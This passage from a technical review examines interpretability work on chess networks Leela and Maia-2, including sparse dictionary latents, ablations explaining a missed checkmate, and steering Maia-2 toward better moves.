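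$$\lVert c^{+} - c^{-} \rVert_1 + \lVert d^{+} \odot d^{-} \rVert_1,$$

where + and − stand for the better and worse line, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A latent in $c$ adds to the loss if its strength differs between the lines, and a latent in $d$ adds to it only if it is active on both. If a $d$ latent has strength 3 on the better line, it costs nothing when it is off on the other and 3 when it has strength 1 there. During training, a linear classifier also had to tell better from worse lines using the $d$ latents. The search therefore supplies labels that influence the dictionary directly, which doesn't happen with an ordinary SAE.

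The $d$ latents are meant to distinguish better lines from worse ones. A classifier using them to do this had an F1 score of 0.566 on new examples, compared with 0.537 using the $c$ latents and 0.578 using both. (Poupart writes that the $c$ latents did better, but the table shows the opposite.) If the two kinds of line were equally common, guessing would score 0.5, so the division between $c$ and $d$ latents worked only slightly. Many of the $c$ latents were nearly dead, and others seemed to respond to particular lines, like entries in a lookup table.

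Poupart describes two latents in detail. One seems to relate to protecting pieces and the other to threats by rooks. Both are hand-picked, and the descriptions are based on the positions that activate them most strongly. Poupart doesn't count how often the descriptions hold or edit the latents to test their effect on Leela's moves. The study offers a way to direct a dictionary towards planning, but doesn't show that the latents represent plans.

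### Tracing a missed checkmate

Lin and colleagues tested latents in a transformer version of Leela much more thoroughly. Alongside the transcoders, they trained sparse attention units, each of which carries a single number from one square to another. The strength of a unit on square $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w \cdot x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is the activation on square $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is how much square $i$ attends to it. Each term in the sum shows how much one square contributes, so researchers can see, for example, that a unit active on h7 gets its information from a bishop on d3.

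For a selection of units, they wrote a rule and measured how well it matched the unit's activity:

| What the unit responds to | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One of my pawns | 100% | 100% |
| A piece that my pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A check that costs me a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A square where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

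Scores are lower for more tactical concepts, as they were for forks and pins in Chess-GPT. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall partly to splitting, where each unit covers a narrower case than the rule. That is plausible, but it means that this unit detects only a tenth of the cases covered by the rule for mate threats.

Their main evidence comes from a position where White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. Leela gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7. The researchers then changed individual units:

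| Change | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three attention units on h7 from reading d3 | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice the output of those three units | 0.7% |
| Copy the unit for "covered by an opposing rook" to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the unit for "my pawn" on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the g2 pawn off the actual board | 91.7% |

Copying the rook unit is the best test of a description. A rook defending h7 would mean the capture was no longer checkmate, and copying the unit reduced the probability by about two thirds. Several later units for queen attacks on h7 also switched off. The edit works like changing a disc in Othello-GPT, except that it changes a relation between pieces rather than the contents of a square.

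The evidence about the bishop is weaker. Blocking the information from d3 lowered the probability by only about five points. Subtracting twice the units' output lowered it much more, but that reverses the signal rather than just removing it. Lin and colleagues attribute the small effect of blocking to several layers carrying similar information.

The last two rows show that the pawn unit has the same effect as the pawn itself, as the unit's description implies, but they don't explain why a pawn on g2 should make Leela miss a checkmate. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes the queen on h3 look protected, so Leela is less likely to move it. They tested this by suppressing a unit for queen exchanges. The checkmate gained only 3.6 points, compared with 62 from removing the pawn unit, so most of the effect must come from some other mechanism.

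They also compared the 100 units that matter most for each of Leela's two leading moves across many positions. On average, only 7% of the units on at least one of the two lists were on both, though this is far more than the 0.17% expected for random lists. Leela therefore seems to evaluate candidate moves largely in parallel. Some units still have no clear description. The case study relies on those that do, so it explains a decision in terms chess players already have.

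### Making Maia-2 play better

Jiao and colleagues tested edits on many positions, which can show how often an edit works and not just that it works in one case. They trained an SAE on Maia-2 and used their labels to find the latents most closely associated with each concept. They amplified those latents in positions where a low-rated player would blunder by ignoring the concept. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random latents. In a separate experiment, they left the activations unedited and retrained only the last layer, which converts activations into move predictions.

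The table shows how often Maia-2 predicted the best move:

| Rating that Maia-2 imitates | Unchanged | Random latents | Concept latents | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

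The retrained layer is linear, so the activations at low ratings must already contain most of the information needed to find the best move. Training the layer only on activations from the highest rating still gave 80.0% in the lowest band. But like a probe's success, this doesn't show how Maia-2 normally chooses moves. The researchers trained a separate layer for each of 71 concepts, and in all but the lowest band these layers did worse than the original on positions about other concepts.

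The concept latents improved play less, but they are better evidence about the dictionary because the moves changed as the labels imply. For example, if the concept is a threat to a piece, a good reply moves or defends the piece. At ratings where Maia-2 would normally miss the best move, the share of replies that failed to address the concept fell from 93.7% to 48.6%, compared with 83.8% for random latents. The accuracy of the concept probes changed by less than one percentage point on average, so the edit seems to have changed how much the concepts influenced the move while leaving them about as easy for the probes to detect.

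The researchers chose the number of latents and the strength of the edit separately for each concept and rating, using training positions where they knew the best move. They tuned the random latents the same way, so the tuning can't explain the gap between those and the concept latents. The experiment can't show whether the SAE found any concept that people lack. The researchers used the labels to choose which latents to amplify, so they couldn't test a latent for an idea outside the list of 172.
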